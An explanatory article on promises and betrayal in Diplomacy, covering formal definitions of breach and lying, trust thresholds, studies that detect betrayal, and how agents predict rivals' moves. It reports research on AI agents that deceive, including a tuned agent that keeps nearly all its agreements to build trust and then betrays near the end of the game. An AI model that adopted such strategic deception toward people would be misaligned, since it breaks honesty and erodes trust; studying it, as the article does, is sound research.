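# Predicting rivals' plans and studying broken agreements in multi-player games

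## What are these games, and what counts as breaking a commitment?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and released it commercially in 1959. It has no dice or cards. Before each round of moves, the players talk, mostly in private, and promise each other what their armies and fleets will do. They then write their orders, which don't have to match their promises. AI researchers have worked on the game since the 1980s, and some now use it as a controlled setting for observing how AI systems make and break promises.

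In Diplomacy, as in other games where several players have partly overlapping interests, a player gains by coordinating with others and sometimes gains more by betraying them. An agent (an AI system that plays) therefore has to judge what the other players, human or artificial, will actually do. Chess and Go are unsuitable for studying this because they have only two players and one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nobody to make a deal with.

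### One turn, one attack

The Diplomacy map is divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven powers starts with three centres, except Russia, which has four, and the remaining twelve are neutral. Players may keep as many units (armies and fleets) as they have centres. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the first player to control 18 centres after an autumn turn wins alone, though the surviving players can instead agree to share a draw equally. Players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and for fifteen minutes before each later one. They may go into another room, spread rumours, and even sign documents. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time.

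Partners are valuable because all units have the same strength and only one unit can occupy a province. Suppose a German army is in Burgundy and a French army is next door in Marseilles. If France orders its army into Burgundy and Germany orders its own to hold, the attack fails because the strengths are equal. But a unit can give up its own move to support another. If an English army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, supports the French attack, the strength is two against one, so the French army enters and the German army must retreat or disband. If France's only other unit nearby is a fleet in Picardy, France needs England's help, because a unit can only support a move into a province it could enter itself, and fleets cannot enter inland provinces such as Burgundy.

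England's support order also has to name the exact move France makes. If the French army goes somewhere else, the support has no effect. The support also fails if another unit attacks the English army in Belgium from any province except Burgundy, even if that attack is unsuccessful. France must order its move before it knows whether England has written the support order.

### Partners in a game with one winner

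France cannot win without taking centres from other players. It starts with three, and taking all twelve neutral centres would bring it to fifteen, still three short of a win. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the game as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always a loss to others, but also as one that requires players to build coalitions. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, attribute both features to the game's design: the seven powers start in rough balance, so nobody gets ahead without an ally, but the aim is an individual victory, so the alliance will eventually stand in somebody's way. Allies can share a draw, which softens the conflict a little. Renegade Game Studios' quick-start rules also allow a game to end after a set number of turns or at a time limit.

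People also play Diplomacy without talking, in a version called No-Press Diplomacy or "gunboat". The standard version is Press Diplomacy ("press" is the hobby's word for messages). Restricted-Press falls between the two, with agents exchanging formal proposals instead of conversing freely. The rules for moving are identical in all three. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) points out that negotiation changes the course of a game only if it leads somebody to choose a different move. Silent players can still signal through their moves. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on training a language model for the game, describes this as tacit communication, in which players read intentions from each other's moves. For instance, players can support a foreign unit without permission, so an unrequested support order can serve as an offer of friendship.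 But silent players make no explicit promises, so they have nothing definite to break.

It is unclear how much talking helps an agent in Diplomacy. In DeepMind experiments by Kramár and colleagues, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as silent ones, but their agreements were binding. Wongkamjan and colleagues found a much smaller effect with Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent, which combines a language model with a planning system. They ran 180 games in which three copies of Cicero could send messages and four played silently. The best form of communication, which allowed only messages about moves, gained 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games. That difference was within the margin of error and much smaller than the 2.8 centres gained by playing France instead of Russia.

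Negotiating may even hold a strong player back. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose language models play France against six copies of a smaller model, and scored each on how long it survived, how many centres it held and how early it won. With negotiation, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. Without negotiation, it led by 3.1 points, which chance would produce only about one time in fifty. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. This is plausible, but it rests on 20 games per model, and the comparison does not separate reluctance from other effects of negotiating.

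### Policy, value and cheap talk

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible move in a given position. We write π_i(s, a) for the probability that player i makes move a in position s, and for any one position these probabilities add up to 1. In Diplomacy, a policy for England might give a probability of 0.7 to supporting France and 0.3 to everything else. A move in Diplomacy is the complete set of orders for all of a player's units, which is one reason the game is so hard to search by computer. Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions per turn at between 10^21 and 10^64, against fewer than 100 in chess.

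The *value* of a position is a player's estimated chance of winning from it. A value function V takes a position s and returns one number for each player, so V_i(s) = 0.2 means that player i has an estimated 20% chance of winning from s. An agent can compare moves by checking which one leads to the position with the highest value for that agent.

*Cheap talk* is an economics term for communication that carries no penalty in itself and binds nobody. Diplomacy's negotiations fit this definition because, under the official rules, even a signed agreement places no restriction on the orders a player may write. Cheap talk can still affect play. For example, England's promise may be the reason France attacks this turn instead of waiting. If England breaks that promise, France may take revenge later, but the rules impose no penalty.

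### What an agreement is, formally

Ordinary promises are vague, and one cannot count breaches without knowing what was promised. Kramár and colleagues get round this by treating an agreement, or contract, as a limit on what each side may do next. Let A_i(s) be the set of all moves open to player i in position s, and A_j(s) the same for player j. An agreement is then a pair

D = (R_i, R_j),

where R_i is the part of A_i(s) that player i may still choose from, and R_j is the corresponding part of A_j(s). Player i commits a *breach* if it makes a move that belongs to A_i(s) but lies outside R_i. In their experiments every agreement covers the coming turn only.

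The sets can be wide or narrow. Under the *peace agreement* in these experiments, a player may not move a unit into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. All other orders are allowed. The narrowest agreements fix every move, so that R_i and R_j each contain a single complete set of orders. An intermediate example in the paper forbids a player to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, requires it to move from Piedmont to Marseilles and leaves its other units free.

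What counts as betrayal depends on how many moves an agreement allows. In the earlier position around Burgundy, now with an English fleet in Holland, England and France could agree to peace, or they could agree on every move and commit the army in Belgium to supporting the French attack. Any other move would break the second agreement, even one that the peace agreement allows.

| England's order to its army in Belgium | Under the peace agreement | Under the agreement that fixes every move |
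|---|---|---|
| Support the French attack on Burgundy | Kept | Kept |
| Support the English fleet in Holland | Kept | Breach |
| Support the German army in Burgundy | Kept | Breach |
| Move into Picardy, where the French fleet stands | Breach | Breach |

If England supports the German army, the French attack fails, and France would surely call that treachery. Yet England has not broken the peace agreement, because Burgundy is neither a French centre nor occupied by a French unit. But under the agreement that fixes every move, England commits a breach if it changes even one harmless order to a fleet on the other side of the map.

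The definition also depends on the orders a player writes, not on their results. If England writes the support order and a German attack on Belgium then cuts the support, France gets no help, but England has kept its commitment. A Diplomacy player can always write a promised order if the rules allow it, but outside board games a promise can also fail because whoever made it never had the means to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) documents this for language models that promise to follow up later when the software around them gives them no way to do so.

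Wongkamjan and colleagues use a simpler test for human conversation. A commitment is broken if a player tells another that it will give a certain order and that order is missing from its final list. This is the same idea in different notation, where R_i is the set of all order lists that include the promised order. The test works for "I will support you into Burgundy" but not for "let's be allies", which rules out no particular order. In one of their examples, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero, playing Turkey, about such an alliance, and their detector could not detect it.

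### Breach, lie, plan and second thoughts

Whether a player has breached an agreement depends only on its moves, so anyone who knows the agreement can check by reading the orders. Other descriptions of a betrayal depend on what the player believed or intended. A player *lies* if it says something it believes to be false in order to mislead the listener. It commits a *premeditated breach* if it makes a promise intending to break it, and then does. It *changes its mind* if it meant the promise at the time but decided otherwise before writing its orders.

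A move reveals little on its own, as this exchange shows. France writes to England: "I'm going from Marseilles to Burgundy. Will Belgium support me?" England answers: "Yes, you have my support. I've heard nothing from Germany." When the players reveal their orders, the English army in Belgium has supported the fleet in Holland instead, and the French attack fails.

England may have decided to protect Holland before France wrote. In that case the breach was premeditated, and the "yes" was also a lie, since it conveyed an intention England did not have. Or England may have meant its answer and changed its mind when Germany threatened Holland five minutes later. If England doesn't tell France, Wongkamjan and colleagues still count the episode as deception, because France acts on a belief that England knows is out of date. A third possibility is that England sincerely promised to help France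 but lied when it denied having a letter from Germany. It then thought the letter over, became afraid and moved to cover Holland. England gives the same order after telling a lie, but it had not planned to break its promise when it made it.

These categories overlap only in part. A premeditated breach always involves a lie about one's own intentions, but a player can lie without breaking any commitment, as when England misleads France about Germany and then supports the attack anyway. A player can also promise in bad faith and later decide to keep the promise, which leaves no breach to detect. Mistakes complicate this further, because the rules hold players to legal orders they wrote in error, and a player who broke a promise on purpose can lie afterwards and call it a mistake. Wizards of the Coast's rulebook gives an example in which Russia promises to leave Prussia but holds there, blocking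 two German moves. The reader knows that Russia lied only from the accompanying text, since the orders would look the same if Russia had changed its mind after promising.

In 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to label their own messages, and the players marked 318 of 7,395 as lies. An automatic comparison of the orders players stated with the orders they submitted found 98 broken commitments in the human messages. The players' labels also covered false claims about third parties and evasive remarks about alliances, which comparing orders cannot detect. The figure of 98 is rough, because only about half of the detections the researchers checked were correct.

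Researchers do not always distinguish lying from breach. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in simple one-round games and defined a lie as any difference between the action announced and the action taken. But the experimenters assigned the announcement, and the model chose only the action. The model therefore had no intention, good or bad, at the moment of promising, so the study measures breach. Shi and colleagues did look for traces of intention in the models' written reasoning, and their scale for rating it has a separate level for neutral phrases such as "changing mind".

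### Two kinds of hidden information

In Diplomacy, every player knows the rules and what counts as winning, which game theorists call *complete* information. But the information is imperfect, because France has to choose its move without seeing the move England is choosing at the same time, and it cannot hear what England and Germany say to each other in private. The game is sometimes described as having perfect information because every player can see every unit, every supply centre and, once a turn is over, every order.

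Each turn, once the players read out their orders, France can compare England's orders with what England promised and see whether England broke its word. Other players may miss the breach. Turkey sees the English army supporting Holland, but it has no reason to consider this a betrayal unless somebody has told it about the promise. England's intention never appears on the board.

In other games the hidden facts last longer. Poker players know only their own cards, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* when describing the programs that have beaten professionals. In games with hidden roles, such as Avalon and Mafia, players do not know who is on their side. Kramár and colleagues left open how their negotiating agents would handle imperfect information, since those agents could see the whole board and, after each turn, every order. Diplomacy has "blind" variants that remove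 this visibility, and *Rules Affecting All Games*, a guide to variant options, lists a setting for them that even lets players give orders to units that do not exist. If France could not see Belgium in such a game and its attack on Burgundy failed, it might not know whether England had withheld the support, a German attack had cut it, or England had never had an army in Belgium.

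## Why does catching a betrayal depend on predicting the other player's moves?

Anyone who knows what England promised in Diplomacy can check it against England's orders at the end of the turn, so catching a betrayal seems at first to require no prediction.

France can read England's orders only after writing its own, which the rules don't let it take back. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harm this can cause. France believed Italy's false promise to move an army from Tyrolia to Munich, and so lost Burgundy to Germany, and then Marseilles. If France had predicted that Italy would do something else, it could have defended Burgundy and kept an army that it had to disband.

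### Before the promise, before the moves and after them

A player can catch a betrayal at three different moments, and they call for different kinds of judgement.

When England makes a promise, France has to decide whether to accept it, ask for something else or look for another partner. If England already plans to break its word, France can find this out only by judging England's intentions. France loses little by turning down a false promise at this point, but accepting one can keep it from making a real agreement, because in one of the negotiation procedures that Kramár and colleagues tested, each agent can settle on only one agreement per turn.

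After England makes its promise, France can still change its orders until the moves happen. During that time, France needs to predict what orders England will write. Judging England's honesty is no longer enough, because England may have meant the promise and changed its mind since.

After the moves, France doesn't need a forecast to catch a betrayal by England, but it can act on what it learns only in later turns, by refusing to deal with England, warning others or retaliating.

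The defensive agents in the 2022 DeepMind study detect a breach only after the partner has moved, by checking whether the agreement allowed that move. Until then, they assume that the partner will comply. When they choose their own orders, they simulate what the partner might do but leave out every move that the agreement forbids. Suppose an agent's policy for England gives a total probability of 0.3 to moves that would break the agreement. Once England has agreed, the agent sets this 0.3 to zero and scales up the other probabilities until they add up to 1.

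The discarded 0.3 would not have been a good estimate of England's dishonesty anyway. The researchers took their policies from agents trained to play without negotiating, so the number describes what England might do if it had promised nothing. The agents do not estimate how much a promise changes a player's behaviour.

Checking afterwards can still discourage betrayal, because a player that expects retaliation has a reason to keep its agreements. This works less well near the end of a game, when the victim has little time left to respond. Kramár and colleagues tuned one deviator to pick the best moment to break an agreement. In the games where it broke one, it waited on average until turn 82 or 93, depending on the negotiation procedure, and the games lasted 101 or 110 turns. It won about 53% of these games, compared with the 14% that an equal share among seven players would give. Betrayal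 doesn't explain all of these wins, since the agent waited for a favourable position and might have won many of the games honestly.

### How sure must a player be before it trusts?

Suppose player A is France, with a fleet in Brest, and player B is England, with a fleet in the neighbouring English Channel. They have agreed to peace. A wants to send its fleet into the Atlantic towards Spain, which would leave Brest empty. If A does this and B keeps the agreement, A's chance of winning is 0.20, but if B sails into Brest, it is 0.08. If A leaves its fleet in Brest, a lone English fleet cannot dislodge it, so A's chance of winning is 0.15 whatever B does.

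Let *p* be the probability that B keeps its word. If A trusts B, its chance of winning is

0.20*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) = 0.08 + 0.12*p*.

This is better than 0.15 only if *p* is greater than 0.07/0.12, or about 58%. Compared with guarding Brest, trusting an honest partner gains 0.05 and trusting a treacherous one loses 0.07, so A needs better than even odds.

| Probability that B keeps its word | A's chance if it trusts | A's chance if it guards | Better choice |
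|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.128 | 0.150 | Guard |
| 58.3% | 0.150 | 0.150 | Either |
| 70% | 0.164 | 0.150 | Trust |
| 90% | 0.188 | 0.150 | Trust |

The threshold depends on the position as well as on the partner. If losing Brest would leave A with a chance of only 0.02, A should trust its partner only when the partner is more than 72% likely to keep the agreement. If guarding Brest would weaken A so much elsewhere that its chance fell to 0.10, the original threshold would drop to 17%. A should then trust even a partner it expected to attack, because guarding Brest would reduce its chance nearly as much as the attack would.

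A good forecast helps A win more often. With the same numbers, suppose B keeps its word in 70% of such positions. A wins 16.4% of the time if it always trusts B and 15% if it always guards. If A knew each time what B was about to do, it could trust the honest promises and guard against the rest, and it would win 18.5% of the time. A gets none of this improvement on that turn if it only reads B's orders afterwards.

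A forecast can be useful without being exact. If A believes B has a 70% chance of keeping the agreement and the true chance is 90%, A still makes the right choice. But if the true chance is 50%, A trusts B when it shouldn't, and its real chance of winning is 0.14.

Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) make similar comparisons using terms from confidence tricks. The *bait* is what the victim would gain by going along with a proposal if the other side kept its word, here 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The *switch* is what the victim loses if it goes along and the other side breaks its word, here 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. In this example, A's threshold is 1 minus the bait divided by the switch, which again gives 58%. A bigger bait lowers the threshold, making trust more attractive, but the researchers also treat it as a possible sign of deception, because an offer can be too good to be true. A generous offer should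 make A ask why B is making it, and the answer may lower *p* by more than the bait lowers the threshold.

### What should change A's forecast?

A's forecast should depend first on what B stands to gain. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.16 if it keeps the peace, 0.19 if it attacks an empty Brest, and 0.13 if it attacks and finds the French fleet still there. If A trusts B and leaves Brest empty, B's deviation gain (the value of its best contract-breaking move minus that of its best contract-keeping move) is 0.03. If A guards Brest, the gain is −0.03, so B is better off keeping its word even if it has no scruples.

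B therefore has to predict A as well. With these numbers, B should attack only if it thinks A is more likely than not to leave Brest empty. B will always attack if A always trusts, and will keep the peace if A always guards, though A will then have stayed at home for nothing. When both players reason this way about a single turn, neither can settle on one choice. The only stable outcome is for B to keep its word 7 times in 12 and for A to trust half the time, because then neither can gain by changing its behavior. In real games the players meet again, so B also has to consider whether A will be strong enough to take revenge.

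*Should I Trust You?* has a third measure, the *edge*, which is what the deceiver gains if the victim goes along with the proposal. If B plans to attack, A's decision to leave Brest empty raises B's chance from 0.13 to 0.19, so the edge is 0.06. This gain gives B a reason to make the promise. But a player with a motive for betrayal may still be honest. In one human game, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, and the researchers' lie detector flagged the message, but Germany kept its promise.

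Past conduct should also count. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online games between people and found that friendships became more stable with age. A friendship two seasons old (a season is one round of talks and moves) had a 35% probability of ending, compared with 23% for players who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. A could start by giving a new friend a 65% chance of staying loyal and an old one 77%. Both would pass a threshold of 58%, but only the old friend would pass one of 72%. These rates are for whole friendships, though, and a single promise may be safer or riskier.

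A record of kept promises is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because a player waiting for a good moment to betray also keeps its promises until then. The deviator that Kramár and colleagues tuned kept at least 99.7% of its agreements, and its partners saw no broken promises before it betrayed them. A should trust B more if B has passed up a good chance to attack than if B has kept its promises only when breaking them would have gained it nothing.

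Messages can also shift the forecast, but only if honest and dishonest partners tend to write different things. Suppose A gives B a 65% chance of keeping its word, and B then sends a message that players send twice as often before attacking as before keeping their word. The odds in B's favour fall from 65:35 to 32.5:35, so the forecast falls to 48% and A should guard Brest. If honest players send that message just as often as dishonest ones, A should stay at 65%, however sinister it sounds.

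### Can people see a betrayal coming?

Niculae and colleagues looked for such signs in 145,000 messages from their 249 games. They inferred friendships from the players' orders, counting two players as friends if they had exchanged at least two consecutive acts of support over at least three seasons. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting its enemy, and whoever committed the first was the betrayer. The researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never broke down. They then compared only the messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

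Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than their counterparts in lasting friendships, a difference that chance would produce about once in a thousand times. The victims used more planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the players who were about to betray them. In one exchange, Germany proposed a detailed plan for dividing up the board, and Austria thanked it warmly, called the plan perfect and then invaded. The planning result is less secure than the sentiment result. Chance would produce it about three times in a hundred, and the researchers compared more than a dozen features, so one or two such results could easily be accidents.

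These signs are real but weak. The researchers trained a statistical model on 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted. It classified 57% of seasons correctly, against 52% by chance. If a detector this accurate had equal rates of false alarms and missed betrayals, a warning from it would lower A's forecast from 65% to just over 58%. That is almost exactly where A should stop trusting, so the warning would give A no clear reason to change its orders.

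Predicting when the betrayal will come is also hard. Niculae and colleagues used a second model to pick out the season just before the last friendly act in friendships that ended in betrayal. Only 14% of the seasons fitted that description. The model scored 0.31 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of cases the model catches. Giving a warning every season would score about 0.25. Of the model's false warnings, 39% were near misses, within two seasons of the last friendly act.

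As the break approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims made more requests and more plans. One possibility the researchers raise is that a partner's demands strain the friendship and hasten its end. In that case, some of these players hadn't planned to betray anyone when they wrote their friendly messages, so their victims had no hidden intention to detect.

The paper claims that its models outperform the human players, who failed to anticipate the betrayals. This comparison is unfair to the players because a betrayal entered the data only if the victim was still cooperating shortly before it, so every victim had missed the signs. A player who saw an attack coming and struck first would count as the betrayer. The results show that the messages contained some information about coming betrayals, but they can't be used to measure how often people use it. The study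 also infers betrayal from hostile moves without checking what the players had promised, so an attack on a friend counts even if it broke no agreement.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) got closer to what players believe by asking them during the game. In 12 games with 17,289 messages, senders marked each message as true or a lie when they sent it, and recipients marked on arrival whether they believed it. Recipients therefore judged each promise before they could see whether the sender kept it. Senders marked 842 messages, about 5%, as lies.

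Recipients doubted about as many messages as senders lied in, 4.3% by a later count, but not necessarily the same ones. Peskov and colleagues report that their best model, which used the conversation and the balance of power between the players, predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. When Wongkamjan and colleagues compared lie detectors in 2025, that model detected only 17% of the lies, and about a quarter of the messages it flagged were lies. If the players were only slightly better, they missed most of the lies, but this inference is rough because the two papers may not have tested the model on the same messages.

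Believing nearly every message is more reasonable than it sounds when 95% of them are honest. If A started with a 95% forecast that a promise would be kept, it would need a sign about 14 times as common before a betrayal as before a kept promise to lower that forecast below 58%. Niculae and colleagues found no sign nearly that strong. But 95% is the share of messages that are honest, not the share of agreements that players keep. Two allies may exchange dozens of honest messages before the one that matters, so 95% is probably too high for a promise that leaves Brest empty.

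Many of the lies weren't about moves. When Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted them by keyword, only 286 of the 842 contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". The others include false excuses and professions of loyalty. In one of the clearer examples of a lie about moves, Russia falsely told Turkey that it would move from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Turkey sincerely agreed, and if it then wrote the support order, it wasted a unit's turn. Labels made when a message is sent also miss any promise that a player meant but later broke.

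Twelve games are also a small sample, and having to judge every message may make players more suspicious than usual. Recipients answer only yes or no, so their answers don't show how confident they are. A player who thinks a promise has a 60% chance of being kept and one who is certain of it would both mark it as true, but if the threshold for acting on the promise is 72%, only the second player should act on it.

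Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, used the same games to study what makes recipients doubt a message. They trained language models to label messages for friendliness, reasoning and talk about each player's moves, and tested which of these were associated with recipients believing the message. Recipients were less likely to believe friendly messages and messages in which senders talked about their own moves. Their distrust of friendliness fits the finding that betrayers are unusually cheerful, so they may be suspicious of roughly the right thing. They may distrust talk about the sender's own moves because it is where senders make promises, which recipients have the most reason to doubt.

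Neither effect explains much about whom people trust. When Jaidka and colleagues tried to predict from the text which messages recipients would doubt, their best F1 score for doubted messages was 0.072. Their models were right about 94% of the time, but a model that assumed recipients believed everything would have been right about 96% of the time. This may be partly because the researchers trained their labelling models only on sentences the senders had marked as true, so those models never learned from the wording of a lie. Recipients could also see the board, which the text leaves out, and work out whether the sender would gain by lying.

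## How does an agent work out what its rivals will do next?

To decide whether to trust B, A needs to know how likely B is to keep its word. The Brest example supplied that probability, but in a real game an agent has to compute it from what it can see, and do the same for the other five players, before writing its orders.

### Why an agent can't check every move

On the first turn of Diplomacy there are 22 units on the board, and each has about ten legal orders. France has three units and therefore about 1,000 possible moves, which a computer could check in an instant. But the result of each move depends on what the other six players do. The orders of all seven players can combine in about 10^22 ways, and a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 300,000 years.

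Later turns have more possible combinations of orders because there are more units and they stand closer together, which gives them more ways to support each other. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) counted the combinations in 21,831 games between people. The median turn had about 10^46 and the largest had about 10^64. Kramár and colleagues' range of 10^21 to 10^64 comes from this work and covers the orders of all seven players together.

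Most of these moves are so weak that no sensible player would make them. An agent can therefore ignore nearly all of them if it has a policy that gives high probability to the moves players actually choose.

### Sampled Best Response

Anthony and colleagues built their agents around a procedure called Sampled Best Response, which Kramár and colleagues later used in their negotiating agents. To choose a move for player A, it works as follows:

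1. Draw a set of candidate moves for A from a policy.
2. Draw M combinations of moves for the other six players, also from a policy.
3. Pair each candidate with each combination and use the rules of the game to compute the next position. Diplomacy has no dice, so this step is exact.
4. Look up A's value in each of these positions, and average the values for each candidate.
5. Play the candidate with the highest average.

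In symbols, the estimated value of candidate move c for player i in position s is

Q̂_i(s, c) = (1/M) × Σ V_i(T(s, (c, a^m))), summed over m = 1, …, M.

Here a^m is the m-th sampled combination of the other players' moves, T gives the position that follows from everyone's moves, and V_i is player i's value in that position.

Suppose A again has a fleet in Brest and B has one in the English Channel. A is choosing whether to move out or hold. The values in this example are new. A samples four combinations of moves for the other players, and B attacks Brest in one of them.

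| Simulation | B's sampled move | A's value if it moves out | A's value if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay in the Channel | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Move to the North Sea | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Stay in the Channel | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Attack Brest | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Mean | | 0.17 | 0.16 |

A moves out because the results of three simulations outweigh the bad result in the fourth. A tests both candidate moves against the same four combinations. If it drew new combinations for each candidate, B might happen to attack more often in one set than in the other, and the comparison would partly reflect chance.

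Four samples are still very few. Suppose B's true chance of attacking is 50%. Moving out is then worth only about 0.13, so A should hold. But four samples will contain one attack or none about 31% of the time, and A will then wrongly move out. With 40 samples, A would make this mistake about 1% of the time.

During training, Anthony and colleagues used only two combinations and 16 candidates, because the agents had to repeat the calculation over millions of turns. In another test, they had one agent play against six copies of a trained network and let it draw samples from the policy those copies were using. With one sample per turn, the agent did no better than an equal share of 14.3%, within the margin of error. It scored 6.3 percentage points above an equal share with two samples and 12.9 points above with four. The test was a favourable case, since an agent seldom has access to its rivals'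 real policy.

The researchers trained the policy, a neural network, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate moves from human games. They then had agents play each other using Sampled Best Response, trained the network to predict the moves that the procedure chose, and repeated the process with the improved network. The policy therefore predicted people's moves at first, and later the moves of other agents trained in the same way.

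### How a promise changes the forecast

Once B has made a promise, Kramár and colleagues' agents rule out the moves it forbids and scale up the rest, which gives a *restricted policy*. If R_B is the set of moves still open to B, the new probability of a move a is

π_B^R(s, a) = π_B(s, a) / Σ π_B(s, a′), summed over all moves a′ in R_B,

for every move in R_B, and zero for every other move. Suppose A and B agree to peace, which forbids B to enter Brest.

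| B's move | Probability before the promise | Probability if A believes the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the Channel | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Move to the North Sea | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Attack Brest | 0.25 | 0 |

The first three simulations in the earlier table are consistent with the agreement, so A can keep them and redraw only the fourth. If the new draw gives 0.21 for moving out and 0.16 for holding, the averages become 0.21 and about 0.16. Moving out now leads by nearly 0.05, up from 0.01 before the promise, so the promise has made A more confident in a move that leaves it open to attack.

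A more cautious agent could estimate how likely B is to keep its promise and divide the probability accordingly. At 80%, it would give 0.48 to staying, 0.32 to the North Sea and 0.20 to the attack. At 75%, the promise would not change the prediction, because the agent already gave B a 75% chance of leaving Brest alone.

The more an agreement specifies, the more A's forecast depends on trusting B. After a peace agreement, A still needs its policy to predict whether B will stay or sail away. If the agreement specifies every order, R_B contains a single move, so the restricted policy gives that move a probability of 1 and the original forecast for B has no effect. A's simulations then don't account for B doing anything else.

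A also has no information about agreements between other players, so it simulates them as if they had made none. It can therefore underestimate the chance of a joint attack. Suppose a German army is in Picardy, next to Brest. If A's policies give B a 20% chance of attacking Brest and Germany a 20% chance of supporting that attack, and A samples the two players separately, both will happen in only 4% of its simulations. If B and Germany have privately agreed to act together, the real figure could be 20%. Anthony and colleagues noticed a related weakness in training, where a standard policy network predicts each player separately and loses the connections between their moves. One of their training methods preserves some of these connections by drawing all the rivals' moves from the same past version of the network. But an agent still can't tell from this which rivals have made a private deal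 in the current game.

### When the rival looks ahead too

In these simulations, B draws its move from a policy, but in the actual games B may also be running Sampled Best Response and choosing whichever move has the highest average. A policy that gives the attack on Brest a probability of 0.25 can then be badly wrong, because B may attack every time if A leaves Brest empty in B's own simulations.

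The policy is also the same for every opponent. Anthony and colleagues' network receives the current board, the board at the last round of moves, the orders since then, the season, the power it is predicting and how many units each power is due to gain or lose. It receives nothing about earlier turns, so a player that has always been loyal and one that has betrayed everyone will get the same forecast if the board and the latest orders are the same. Kramár and colleagues' defensive agents remember who has broken an agreement, but they use this only to change how they treat that player, and the underlying policy stays fixed.

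The silent and negotiating agents in the 2022 experiments used the same policy network, so each agent's forecasts started from a good description of its opponents. The results therefore probably overstate how well the agents predict their rivals. The same agent could be much worse at predicting an opponent trained in another way.

Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can do arbitrarily badly against any policy other than the one it responds to. Suppose A learns that B always attacks Brest, so A always keeps a fleet there to guard it. If B notices and stops attacking, A's fleet is wasted. If A then moves the fleet away, B has a reason to attack again. Agents that keep responding to each other's latest policy can cycle like this without improving.

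Colonel Blotto is a simple game in which players secretly divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. In experiments with this game, agents that repeatedly computed an exact best response to the latest policy made no progress. Sampled responses worked much better, apparently because random samples make an agent's moves varied and harder to exploit. Another remedy is *fictitious play*, in which an agent responds to a mixture of its rivals' past policies instead of only the newest one. In Diplomacy, the strongest of the three main training methods combined Sampled Best Response with fictitious play.

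But the trained agents were still predictable enough to exploit. One opponent designed to counter a trained agent's policy won 48% of its games against six copies of that agent. So an agent that predicts its training partners well may still be predictable to a new opponent.

### Keeping forecasts close to human play

If B might be reasoning about A, an agent can try to work out both players' moves together. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, do this while keeping every player's simulated behaviour close to what people usually do. Their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, starts with an *anchor policy* τ_i, which a network learns by imitating human games. It then treats each player i as trying to maximise

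U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ_i × D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

The first term is the player's expected reward, given its own policy π_i and everyone else's policies π_−i. The second is a penalty for departing from human habits. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the sum of π_i(a) × log(π_i(a)/τ_i(a)) over all moves a, so it is zero if the two policies are identical and large if player i often makes moves that people rarely make. The number λ_i sets the size of the penalty.

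If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy for player i under this formula has a simple form. The probability of each move is proportional to

τ_i(a) × exp(u_i(a)/λ_i).

To predict a rival's move, the agent starts from how often people make that move and raises the probability if the move would benefit the rival. The forecast stays close to the human rate when λ is large and shifts towards the rival's best move as λ shrinks.

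In the earlier Brest example, if B attacked, it gained 0.03 when Brest was empty and lost 0.03 when the French fleet was at home. If A left Brest empty, it gained 0.05 when B kept the peace and lost 0.07 when B attacked. Suppose that people in B's position attack 30% of the time and people in A's position leave Brest empty 60% of the time. The forecast for B then depends on λ and on whether B expects A to respond.

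| λ | Forecast of an attack if A is certain to leave Brest empty | Forecast of an attack if both players anticipate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 42% |
| 0.001 | Over 99% | 42% |

With a small λ and no reaction from A, the predicted chance that B takes the free centre is close to 100%. Once the calculation allows A to guard Brest more often, attacking becomes less attractive and the chance falls to about 42%. This is close to the result without a human anchor, in which B keeps its word 7 times in 12 and attacks the other 5.

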